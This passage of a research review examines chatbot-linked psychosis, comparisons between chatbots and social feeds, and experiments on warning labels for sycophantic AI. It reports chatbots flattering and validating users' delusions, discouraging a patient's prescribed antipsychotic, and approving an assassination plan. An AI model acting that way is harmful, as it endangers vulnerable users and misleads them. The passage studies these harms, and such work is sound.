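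*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a transcript to describe a male patient in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and he discussed this at length with GPT-4o.

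The chatbot sensibly told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release a two-hour recording of his thoughts unedited. But it also told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it suggested that his willingness to ask was a sign he did not have it. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed in the emergency department, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug.

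Doctors detained him under mental health law. He then agreed to take olanzapine, began to sleep normally and followed a care plan that included "no ChatGPT". He improved within two weeks, but so many things had changed at once that his recovery is weak evidence about the chatbot's role. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports another case in which chatbot-related and drug-induced psychosis occurred together.

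### Simulated patients

Researchers can use simulated conversations to test how a chatbot responds to a deluded person without putting anyone at risk. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 16 such conversations, each with 12 turns in which a delusion gradually develops. The conversations come in pairs, with the danger stated openly in one version and only implied in the other. A second language model scores whether the chatbot's replies confirm the delusion, help the user do something harmful, or offer a safety intervention, such as suggesting that the user seek help.

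*An Echo Chamber of One*, the later review by Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), reports that every model reinforced delusions to some degree and that, on average, the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a 2026 study in which three versions of ChatGPT all frequently gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people used.

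These tests show that a chatbot can fail even when the signs of illness are fairly clear. But a simulated patient cannot become more deluded, so the tests do not measure how such replies affect a real person.

### How a conversation could feed a delusion

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, only seven of them about AI psychosis. Most of that work was theoretical. Researchers cannot ethically try to make people delusional, so the evidence for each proposed mechanism is indirect.

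The most obvious way a chatbot can reinforce a delusion is by validating it. People in the early stages of psychosis often sense that something strange is happening to them and are "hungry for answers", as Julia Sheffield of the Vanderbilt team told Psychiatric News. Many people with psychosis also reach conclusions on little evidence and tend to see intentions behind events. Someone who thinks the neighbours are sending signals through their porch light may hear from a friend that the bulb is probably loose. A chatbot that agrees about the signals removes that check. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that therapists validate patients too, but combine support with gentle confrontation. A therapist can acknowledge a patient's fear without agreeing that the neighbours are spying.

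A chatbot can also add details to a belief that the user had not thought of. Augustin and colleagues describe a man who asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. It reportedly found references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Delusional beliefs can also begin innocently. One of Moore's participants started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

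When a chatbot elaborates on a delusional belief, it may be more persuasive because it writes in the user's own terms. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, in which the model adapted its language mostly in response to the user's first message, while users gradually moved toward some features of the model's style. Nobody has tested whether this shared language makes delusions more likely.

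Chatbots sometimes make claims about the user's importance or the chatbot's own nature. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 58 of the 102 people with delusions had grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, and 35 had persecutory ones. In psychosis generally, persecutory delusions are the most common kind. Chatbots' praise for users could explain the difference, but people who believe they have made great discoveries may also be more likely to talk to chatbots, or to be noticed by relatives who submit reports.

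Almost half of the 102 people believed that an AI was conscious. That belief alone would not make someone deluded, since 10 to 20% of American adults share it, according to a 2026 YouGov poll that Au Yeung and colleagues cite. But it can support stranger beliefs, because someone who thinks a chatbot is a conscious superintelligence has a reason to trust what it tells them about physics. From their reading of the logs, Moore and colleagues thought that claims of sentience had made it easier for other delusions to develop in this way.

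Memory across sessions could let a delusion continue after a conversation ends. The median conversation in the logs had only 14 messages, yet some users exchanged tens of thousands over several months, so the delusion had to carry over from one conversation to the next. Some users carried it over themselves by pasting in a message meant to restore "their" chatbot's personality. ChatGPT began to draw on past chats in April 2025, and in Morrin's reports the harm most often began between April and September of that year. But OpenAI also released an unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o that April, and more people were using chatbots every month. Only 86 of the 185 reports gave a date, so we cannot separate these possible causes by timing.

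Loss of sleep and withdrawal from other people could do damage even if the chatbot said nothing false. A chatbot will answer at four in the morning, when a friend would be asleep. Going without sleep can worsen mania, but mania also keeps people awake, and Shah and Morrin's patient had taken stimulants as well. Reports of isolation are equally hard to interpret. Isolation was mentioned in 57% of Morrin's reports, but companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, so many of these people may already have been lonely. Isolation matters whether it began before or after the chatbot use because, as Tong and colleagues explain, it leaves a person with fewer chances to hear a more ordinary explanation.

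These mechanisms could reinforce one another, as the formal models of a spiral describe. For example, a man who stays up all night discussing a theory with a chatbot might be too tired to see his friends the next day, and then have only the chatbot to ask about it.

### Shared delusion

Psychiatrists have long known of *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share a delusion. Typically, one person develops the delusion and passes it to another who tends to defer to them. Separating the two is a standard part of treatment, because the second person may then give up the belief.

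Several researchers have compared AI-associated delusions to *folie à deux*, but the roles don't fully match. The user usually brings the belief, as the first person does in that condition. Yet the user also defers to the chatbot, as the second person would, and *Lost in Delusion* describes the chatbot's role in Torres's case as an "oracle authority". The chatbot has no illness of its own and may support someone else's different belief a moment later.

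The comparison suggests that if a chatbot is helping to maintain a user's delusion, the user should improve when access to the chatbot ends. The published cases do not settle this, because Pierre's patient stopped her medication around the time she went back to the chatbot, and Shah and Morrin's patient began treatment when he stopped using it.

### What the percentages count

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. With 800 million weekly users, that came to roughly 560,000 people. Nobody outside the company has validated the estimate. It counts signs in messages without identifying their cause, so it would include people whose illness began before they used ChatGPT.

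Many people with psychosis would use ChatGPT even if it never harmed anyone. The World Health Organization estimates that around one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, more than 2.5 million of them would have it. Most would presumably show no obvious signs in a given week. But a program that looks for such signs can also mistake role-play for delusion, an error that Moore and colleagues had to work hard to reduce.

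The Danish figure is also 0.07%, but it is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes mention a harm. Neither figure measures the chance that a chatbot will make an ordinary user deluded. To estimate that, researchers would have to follow a large group of users, including the many who talk to chatbots for hours a day and remain well, and compare them with similar people who do not use chatbots.

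### Trigger, accelerant, content or refuge

There are at least four ways to explain why someone with psychosis has been talking to a chatbot, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot triggers the illness | Symptoms first appear after heavy use | More first episodes among heavy users than among otherwise similar people |
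| The chatbot accelerates an illness already under way | Mild symptoms come first, then worsen faster with use | Faster decline during periods of use and improvement when use stops |
| The chatbot supplies only the content | Delusions mention AI more often, but psychosis is no more common or severe | The same number and course of episodes as before, with new themes |
| People who are already ill turn to chatbots | Use rises after symptoms begin | Little change in the illness when use stops |

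The idea that technology merely supplies the content of delusions has a long history. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients believed that radios and televisions were sending them messages. Carlbring and Andersson regard AI psychosis as a modern form of this problem. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it fit this explanation well.

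This argument cannot easily account for every case. Shah and Morrin's patient might have refused olanzapine anyway, since he did not think he was manic, but the chatbot, unlike a television, could answer his questions about the drug, and it gave him arguments for refusing it. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists another case, in which an AI told a woman with well-managed schizophrenia that her diagnosis was wrong, and she relapsed. Carlbring and Andersson themselves accept that a medium that talks back may carry more risk.

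Acceleration currently has the most support, because the Vanderbilt researchers judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in most of their 28 cases. But they relied on doctors' notes and a rating system that no one has validated clinically. Some patients may have used chatbots more because they were getting worse.

The evidence that chatbots trigger psychosis in healthy people is weaker, consisting mainly of a few case reports and three Vanderbilt patients. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* explains that psychosis often begins when an event such as a breakup or a first experience with a strong drug affects someone who is already vulnerable, and suggests that a chatbot could be a new event of this kind. The chatbot might then bring forward an episode that would have happened a few years later. Researchers would need to follow people for years to distinguish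 such an episode from one that would never have happened without the chatbot.

Dated chat logs linked to medical records would help distinguish between the explanations. They could show whether the first strange idea came before or after heavy chatbot use, and whether the user or the chatbot raised it. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford planned to start such a study in 2026, comparing patients' logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records (UCSF, 2026). To test whether chatbots were responsible, they would also need logs from similar people who stayed well.

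Researchers could also test whether a chatbot's agreement makes psychosis worse by checking whether hospital admissions among users rise after a model becomes more sycophantic and fall after the company fixes it. A single hospital would see too few cases to detect this pattern. Vanderbilt found only 28 cases in more than three years, so researchers would need data from many hospitals, and probably from the companies.

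All four explanations could also apply to the same person at different times. A lonely man in the early stages of psychosis might turn to a chatbot for company, get worse as it agrees with him, and finally come to believe that the chatbot is a god.

### Whether "AI psychosis" should be a diagnosis

"AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues give arguments for and against making it one. A recognised name would remind doctors to ask patients about chatbot use, and agreed criteria would let researchers in different hospitals count cases the same way. Gaming disorder is a precedent, since its addition to diagnostic manuals drew attention to harmful gaming. Regulators could also track cases much as they track drug side effects, which would put pressure on developers.

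The reported cases may also differ from typical psychosis. Patients usually have delusions without clear hallucinations or disorganised speech. They withdraw from other people but remain intensely sociable with the chatbot. They also welcome its guidance, whereas people with delusions of control feel that an outside force is imposing on them. Tong and colleagues, however, see a closer resemblance to schizophrenia, including a possible loss of motivation. Both descriptions rely heavily on cases reported in the press.

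Existing diagnoses may be enough, because doctors already record stressful events that contribute to an episode and could record chatbot use in the same way. Shah and Morrin's patient received a diagnosis of a substance-induced manic episode, which fits the evidence better than a label that blames the chatbot. The term "AI psychosis" implies a cause that nobody has established. It could also add to the stigma of mental illness and distract from other harms, such as chatbots that encourage eating disorders or give endless reassurance to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

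The label "AI psychosis" can also change the people it describes. Someone who has read about it may interpret their own experience that way, perhaps after discussing it with a chatbot, and later cases will then look more like the published description.

For now, the objections to a new diagnosis seem stronger. Doctors can ask about chatbots without one, and researchers can agree on a definition for counting cases without deciding that it names a separate illness. Even agreeing on a definition will be difficult. When pairs of clinicians read the reports that Morrin and colleagues collected, their agreement on whether a report described a new mental illness was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

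## Do chatbots amplify beliefs in the same way as feeds?

In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin describes the effect of a flattering chatbot as "a sort of echo chamber for one". The term "echo chamber" comes from research on social media. Chatbots can form the same kind of feedback loop with a user as feeds do, but they differ from feeds in at least five ways that could strengthen or weaken the loop.

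| | Feed | Chatbot | Likely effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Selects existing posts | Writes a reply for one person | Chatbots can reinforce more unusual beliefs |
| Knowledge of the user | Infers interests from behaviour | Often reads the belief in the user's own words | Closer agreement, or better correction |
| Approval | Likes from many people | One apparent listener | Unclear |
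| Audience | Others can see and contest a post | Usually nobody else sees the reply | Less contradiction, but also less hostility |
| Aim of the software | Engagement | Good ratings, among other things | More agreement and less outrage |

No published experiment appears to have compared the same material delivered through a feed and through a chatbot, so most of the evidence on how the two differ is indirect.

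### Material written for one person

A feed can show only what someone has already posted. A parent who suspects a vaccine is unsafe can find plenty of videos that support her suspicion. But if she came to believe that the batch number was a message from her late father, a feed would have almost nothing for her, while a chatbot could discuss the number for as long as she wanted. Similarly, the man who had ChatGPT search his restaurant receipt for hidden messages could not have found a video about that receipt. Chatbots can therefore reinforce beliefs that nobody else holds, which include many delusions.

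For common beliefs, it is less clear that the difference between chatbots and feeds matters. A chatbot can tailor its agreement to the user, but it can also include an objection in the same reply, whereas a video often argues only one side. In experiments, chatbots instructed to agree with users hardened their political views within minutes, while slanted YouTube suggestions did not, but the experiments used different topics and measures.

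### Telling the software what one thinks

A parent might linger on an alarming video because she believes it, or because she is a nurse who wants to rebut it. A feed's software records the same pause either way. A chatbot often has much better information, because she tells it what she thinks. That makes it easier for the chatbot to flatter her, but also to correct her, as chatbots have done by arguing against the evidence people gave for conspiracy theories.

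Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, compared conversation with web search. They asked 115 Americans to research a disputed topic, such as whether to forgive student debt, and write a short essay. Participants used a search engine, a GPT-4 chatbot that cited its sources, or one that didn't. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of articles. The researchers scored each person by subtracting the share of queries that opposed their existing view from the share that supported it. Someone with three supporting queries and two opposing ones would score 20%.

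The average score was 1.5% with the search engine and 15–16% with the chatbots. People wrote more opinionated queries to the chatbots, including one that began "College here in the USA is disgusting overpriced and greedy".

These one-sided queries hardly changed people's stated attitudes in any group, and the essays leaned toward people's original views by about the same amount. However, chatbot users agreed more with a new article on their own side than with one on the other, by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 among search-engine users. The query scores also don't capture some of the selection in web search, because those users chose which articles to open, averaging 4.5 on their own side and 3.3 on the other.

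In a second experiment, the researchers slanted some chatbots toward the user's view. The average query score rose to 43%, compared with 16% for the neutral chatbots, so the slant made people's next questions more one-sided. This is the closest experimental parallel to the loop in a feed. Attitudes moved 0.27 points further in their original direction on a six-point scale, but the difference from the neutral group was just short of statistical significance. Users did not rate the slanted chatbot as significantly more biased in their favour than the neutral one. A chatbot slanted against their view did not make their queries more balanced. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so these comparisons are weaker than fully randomised ones.

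Later work suggests that search engines share this problem with chatbots. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied how people's one-sided searches combine with software that returns narrow results. Their 21 studies had 9,906 participants and included both Google and ChatGPT, according to Price (2025) in *Search Engine Results and Confirmation Bias*. Prompting users to correct for their narrow searches did little, but broader answers from either a search engine or a chatbot made people more willing to revise their beliefs.

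A chat box also gives people few hints about what else they could ask. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looking for live events did worse with a chatbot alone than with ordinary search filters, because they had to guess what the catalogue contained. People with both did about as well as those with filters alone. A chatbot will usually stay on the subject of a vaccine for as long as a parent keeps asking about it, whereas a feed brings up other subjects unasked. In the TikTok audit, the feed soon replaced most anti-vaccine videos with other material.

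### One listener instead of a crowd

Likes can push extreme articles up a ranking, and they may also change what people post. Brady and Finkel argue in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that users who get likes for expressing outrage learn to express more of it. A chatbot's agreement doesn't show that a belief is popular, but it may persuade the user more if they consider the chatbot impartial.

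*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people on how AI's authority can spread a bias. In one, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and chose "sad" slightly too often. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this tendency, and new participants who saw the AI's judgements became more biased themselves. Across the experiments, interacting with AI increased people's biases more than interacting with other people did. The Debrief reported that people were less influenced when the researchers told them the AI's judgements came from a person. Accurate AI improved people's judgement.

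The AI in the face experiment did not adapt its answers to please anyone, so the results are evidence about trust in machines more than about flattery. The extra trust may also depend on the task, since in the experiments on personal quarrels, agreement swayed people about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a person.

### "Hallucinating with" a chatbot

Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, gives a philosophical explanation of why a single listener could matter so much. She starts from distributed cognition, the theory that the tools and people we think with are part of our thinking. In a well-known example, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's who relies on a notebook to remember where a museum is. They argue that the notebook is part of his memory. Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot instead. It lists his favourite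 places in New York and adds a museum that does not exist. Because Otto uses the chatbot to remember, he ends up with a false memory as well as a false belief. Osler calls this hallucinating with the AI, using "hallucinating" loosely to cover false beliefs and memories.

In Osler's more important case, the false belief comes from the user. Jaswant Singh Chail told his AI companion, Sarai, that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai said it was impressed and told him his plan was viable. On Christmas Day 2021, Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler argues that Sarai was both a tool for developing the plan and something like a companion who approved of it. A notebook could not have approved of the plan, and a friend might have objected to it.

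Approval matters in this account because people use one another to check what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise may ask their partner whether they hear it too. A chatbot can seem to provide the same check, but it starts from the user's own description of the world. A cult or a conspiracy forum can also confirm a false belief, but a person has to find one whose members share it.

Osler's argument is theoretical, and because Chail had psychosis, nobody knows what he would have done without Sarai. Osler calls it speculative that the chatbot helped turn his delusion into action. In one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, ordinary users also valued validation much less from a chatbot than from someone close to them, though people with nobody close may feel differently. Osler's practical point holds even if her theory is wrong. Better fact-checking would do little to correct many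 personal beliefs, because a chatbot cannot look up whether a user's mother is hiding an inheritance.

### Out of sight

Other people can dispute a false post, fact-checkers can label it, and researchers can find it, but they can't do this with a chatbot reply that only the parent sees. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) argues that such private reinforcement is harder to detect. But privacy might also make it easier for the parent to back down. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) points out that people use public arguments partly to defend their own group, and she has no group to impress when she talks to a chatbot. None of the experiments on chatbots varied privacy by itself.

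Beliefs formed in private can still spread. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) adds a friend to Chandra and colleagues' simulation. The friend talks to the user after the user has talked to the chatbot, and trusts what the user says. When the chatbot always flattered a naive user, ten rounds of conversation with that user shifted the friend's belief by about 10%. Users who knew about the flattery almost never became deluded, yet their effect on the friend was 85 to 95% as large as that of naive users. However, Konigsberg measures these effects against a case in which the user talked to an impartial chatbot and so had probably learned the truth. Some of the effect therefore comes from the friend not hearing the truth, rather than from hearing something false.

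### Engagement and approval

People often engage with posts they hate, so a feed might show a worried mother a post mocking mothers like her because she is likely to reply. A chatbot trained on users' ratings would learn to avoid such mockery. We should therefore expect feeds to make people more hostile and chatbots to make them more sure of themselves. The experiments roughly fit this. Hostile posts on X made people feel colder toward the opposing political party, and agreeable chatbots left people more convinced that they were right in a quarrel.

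Brady and Finkel expect the difference to shrink as chatbots adopt social media's business model. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and had more than 600 advertisers within weeks. The company says advertisements do not influence the answers. Brady and Finkel predict that a company that earns money from attention will still gradually favour whatever keeps people talking, even if no advertiser influences an answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of models showed little sign of this.

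### Could a whole population lock itself in?

Feeds personalise their rankings, but developers mostly train a chatbot on the pooled preferences of all its users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could create a single echo chamber for everybody. Users tell a chatbot what they think, developers train the next version on that data, and users then hear their own opinions as if they came from an independent source.

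In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of users try to estimate some quantity. The users keep receiving new evidence of their own. The AI combines their estimates and reports the result, and each user then combines it with her own evidence. The group locks in to a false value if:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here *N* − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's. The product of the three measures how much of the AI's confidence comes back to it through the users. If it exceeds 1, that returned confidence grows faster than new evidence can correct it. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just slightly above 0.1.

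The weights may shrink as the group grows, so having millions of users does not necessarily make this condition easy to meet. If the AI averaged its users' beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI more than themselves.

Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the scale, so a population can become more uniform and more extreme at once. However, copies of one model may converge more readily than people do.

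Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations with GPT models and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. The trend in variety turned downward after each of three model updates. But over the whole period, variety fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 ones. Among the heaviest users, updates were linked to less variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The concepts people mention are also not the same as their beliefs, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

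### The case that chatbots bring people together

Some writers expect chatbots to undo part of the damage they attribute to social media. The philosopher Dan Williams, whom Roper (2026) quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, calls social media "a democratising technology" that moved influence away from experts, and language models "a technocratising force" that moves it back. Feeds give people different material, while millions of people ask the same few models their questions. If those models draw on broad and mostly expert sources, their users should get similar, fairly moderate answers.

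Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested chatbots on simulated users for the *Financial Times* and found that every chatbot nudged them away from the most extreme positions. James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that the analysis calculated each user's final opinion by giving a weight of 80% to their first opinion and 20% to the chatbot's reply. A user at 90 on a 100-point scale who got a reply at 50 would therefore end at 82. This calculation produces moderation whenever the reply is more moderate than the user, so the test measures the chatbots' answers but not how people respond to them.

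AI answers seem to be more uniform than web search results. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results and found less variety in AI answers than in traditional results for every category of information. AI search also linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites.

Experiments with real people have produced mixed results on whether chatbots make opinions more alike. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, ordinary chatbot advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Chatbots also reduced polarisation in two experiments with 1,035 people in Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2026), but these chatbots were designed to argue against participants' most polarised views. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), discussing political issues with a language model increased the standard deviation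 of people's opinions by 0.11, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the original deliberative poll, an organised discussion among citizens. The increase means that opinions became less alike, but not necessarily that the model reinforced them, since the spread can also grow when undecided people take sides.

If chatbots do make opinions more alike, the effect is good or bad depending on whether the shared opinion is right. More agreement that a safe vaccine is safe would be a clear gain, but a shared error would be harder to notice because fewer people would disagree with it.

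Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that chatbots can also do both, giving users uniform answers and reinforcing their beliefs. The parent and her trusting neighbour might get the same answer to a neutral question about the vaccine, but different answers after each has said what she believes.

### How far the comparison goes

Chatbots most resemble feeds in their feedback loop, since a chatbot that favored its users' views made their next questions more one-sided. The comparison is weaker for the role of other users, because a chatbot can support a belief that no one else holds, and for hostility, which helps a post on a feed but would usually earn a chatbot poor ratings.

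Results from one technology also may not apply to the other. Like-minded posts had no detectable effect on attitudes in the Facebook experiment, but little of what people saw there was political. A parent who asks a chatbot about a vaccine may spend the whole conversation on that subject. To compare the two directly, researchers could randomly assign people with the same suspicion to use a feed, a chatbot or neither for several months, and measure their beliefs before and after. The same facts would be available in the feed and the chatbot.

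## Do warnings about agreeable chatbots reduce their influence?

The simplest way to protect users would be to put a warning above the chat window. This would cost a company almost nothing and leave the chatbot unchanged, and some proposed laws would require it. When a chatbot agrees with people, such warnings lower their opinion of it but seem to do little to change their conclusions, although a few sentences of warning can substantially reduce the influence of a chatbot that argues against them.

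### Banners above a conversation about a quarrel

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,610 people who had been in a dispute with someone, for example because they had excluded that person or interfered in their business. Participants discussed the dispute with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and not to suggest steps such as an apology unless the user asked about them.

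One group saw no banner. A second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third saw a warning about sycophancy: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

The AI-only banner made no detectable difference to any outcome. Both sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to return to it. These effects were small, and the largest was a drop in moral trust (d = 0.18 with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one).

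After the conversation, participants rated whether they had been in the right. They also rated how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table shows how much each banner improved these answers. An improvement means that people felt less in the right or were more willing to repair the relationship.

| Banner | Feeling less in the right: d (95% interval) | More willing to repair: d (95% interval) |
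|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Sycophancy warning with harms | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of these effects was statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if the upper end of its interval was below 0.15. Just two of the six results clearly meet this rule, both for willingness to repair. The shorter sycophancy warning fails it on both outcomes. By the study's own standard, that warning might still have had a small but worthwhile effect, so the paper's title is too strong.

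The difference in statistical significance makes the contrast between what people thought of the chatbot and how much it influenced them look sharper than it is. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 with both warnings, which was statistically significant. Self-rated rightness fell by 0.08 and 0.09, which was not, but estimates this close together could easily reflect effects of the same size. The contrast is clearer between moral trust, which fell, and willingness to repair, which hardly changed.

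Other experiments had similar results. Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) tested six interventions with 3,982 people. On average, the interventions made the chatbot seem less objective (g = 0.23) but reduced attitude change only slightly (g = 0.04). Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

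### How much influence was there to remove?

Everyone in the banner experiment talked to a chatbot that agreed with them, so the experiment cannot show how much that agreement influenced them or what share of that influence a warning removed.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* provides the best available comparison. On the same seven-point scale, people felt 1.04 points more in the right after talking to a similar agreeing chatbot than after talking to a critical one. A warning that removed half of this difference would lower ratings by 0.52 points. The intervals in the banner experiment extend only to 0.20 standard deviations, which is 0.3 points if answers had a plausible standard deviation of 1.5 points. For the intervals to reach 0.52 points, the standard deviation would have to be 2.6 points, and the largest possible on this scale is about 3. The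 warnings therefore almost certainly did not remove half of the difference between agreeing and critical chatbots.

But some of that difference may have come from the criticism, since Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase in blame when they compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one. If agreement by itself raises people's sense of being right by only 0.3 points, halving that effect would lower ratings by 0.15 points (d = 0.10), about as much as the sycophancy warnings did. The warnings may therefore have removed much of agreement's effect if that effect is small, but hardly any of it if it is large.

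The same problem arises with political attitudes. Rathje's agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 points out of 100. If the standard deviation is about 25 points, a warning that halved this shift would have an effect of only about d = 0.05. So the average reduction of 0.04 that Ye, Kraut and Rathje found is hard to interpret without knowing how far people moved when they had no warning.

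### Warnings about a chatbot that argues

Persuasive chatbots have a larger effect to begin with, so experiments on them can detect a reduction more easily. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Others read no warning. The chatbot then argued against each participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant started near the middle.

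In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. They answered four questions about housing and zoning and chose whether $100 should go to a charity that opposes gentrification or one that promotes mixed-use development. People who had read the warning ended up 1.81 points less favourable to the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

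In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. Compared with no warning, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance. A warning that also told people which side the chatbot would take reduced it by 3.50 points, which was significant, but the difference between the two warnings was not. Naming the side may add little because it becomes clear as soon as the chatbot starts to argue.

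Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). They seem to have made people warier of persuasion, but they did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole.

The 48% reduction is less certain than it looks. Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.42 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's position. Warnings reduced this movement by an average of 2.06 points, with an interval from 0.73 to 3.40. Dividing 2.06 by 8.42 gives about 24%, half the published percentage. This is not a proper estimate, because the two averages weight the experiments differently, but it shows how much the percentage depends on the method.

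For each combination of warning and topic, or of warning and style of argument, Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage of belief change that the warning removed. They then combined these percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which could have made the overall percentage too high. The second experiment had only about 27 people per topic in each condition. If the unwarned people on one topic happened to change their beliefs a lot, the warning would seem to have removed a large percentage of the change. That percentage would also look unusually precise, because it is calculated by dividing by the unwarned people's change, so it would get extra weight.

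Another problem could have made the estimated percentage reduction too low. Suppose a participant who would usually rate her support for the death penalty at 75 happens to answer 82 the first time. Her second answer will probably be closer to 75, even if the chatbot has no effect on her. But because the chatbot argued against her view, the researchers would count the change as movement toward the chatbot's position. This tendency is called regression to the mean. Because of it, Orchinik and Rand caution that the change from before to after the conversation is not a clean measure of persuasion. If the true persuasive effect was smaller than 8.42 points, a 2.06-point reduction would be a larger share of it. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still sound, since regression to the mean affects both groups.

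A second experiment avoids this problem. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, randomly assigned each of 1,500 British adults one of 60 policies and a chatbot that argued for it, so the chatbot's side did not depend on the participant's starting view. They chose policies on which Hackenburg's chatbots had been especially persuasive. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label stating that the chatbot was AI. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points. The label added little information, since 98% of people who saw no label still said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot.

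A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions. They learned which position it would argue for, that it would use facts and evidence, and that it was told not to admit it was trying to persuade them. Their support rose by 6.3 points. Compared with no label, the disclosure reduced persuasion by an estimated 6.77 points (4.36 to 9.19), or a little over half. Afterwards, 79% of this group recalled the disclosure, and the researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.57 points among people who took it in.

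This result is stronger evidence than the 48% figure for the claim that a warning can roughly halve a chatbot's persuasive effect. But the disclosure contained several pieces of information, and the researchers cannot tell which mattered. Participants also had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, whereas outside an experiment many would probably have left as soon as they read the disclosure.

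### Warnings during the conversation

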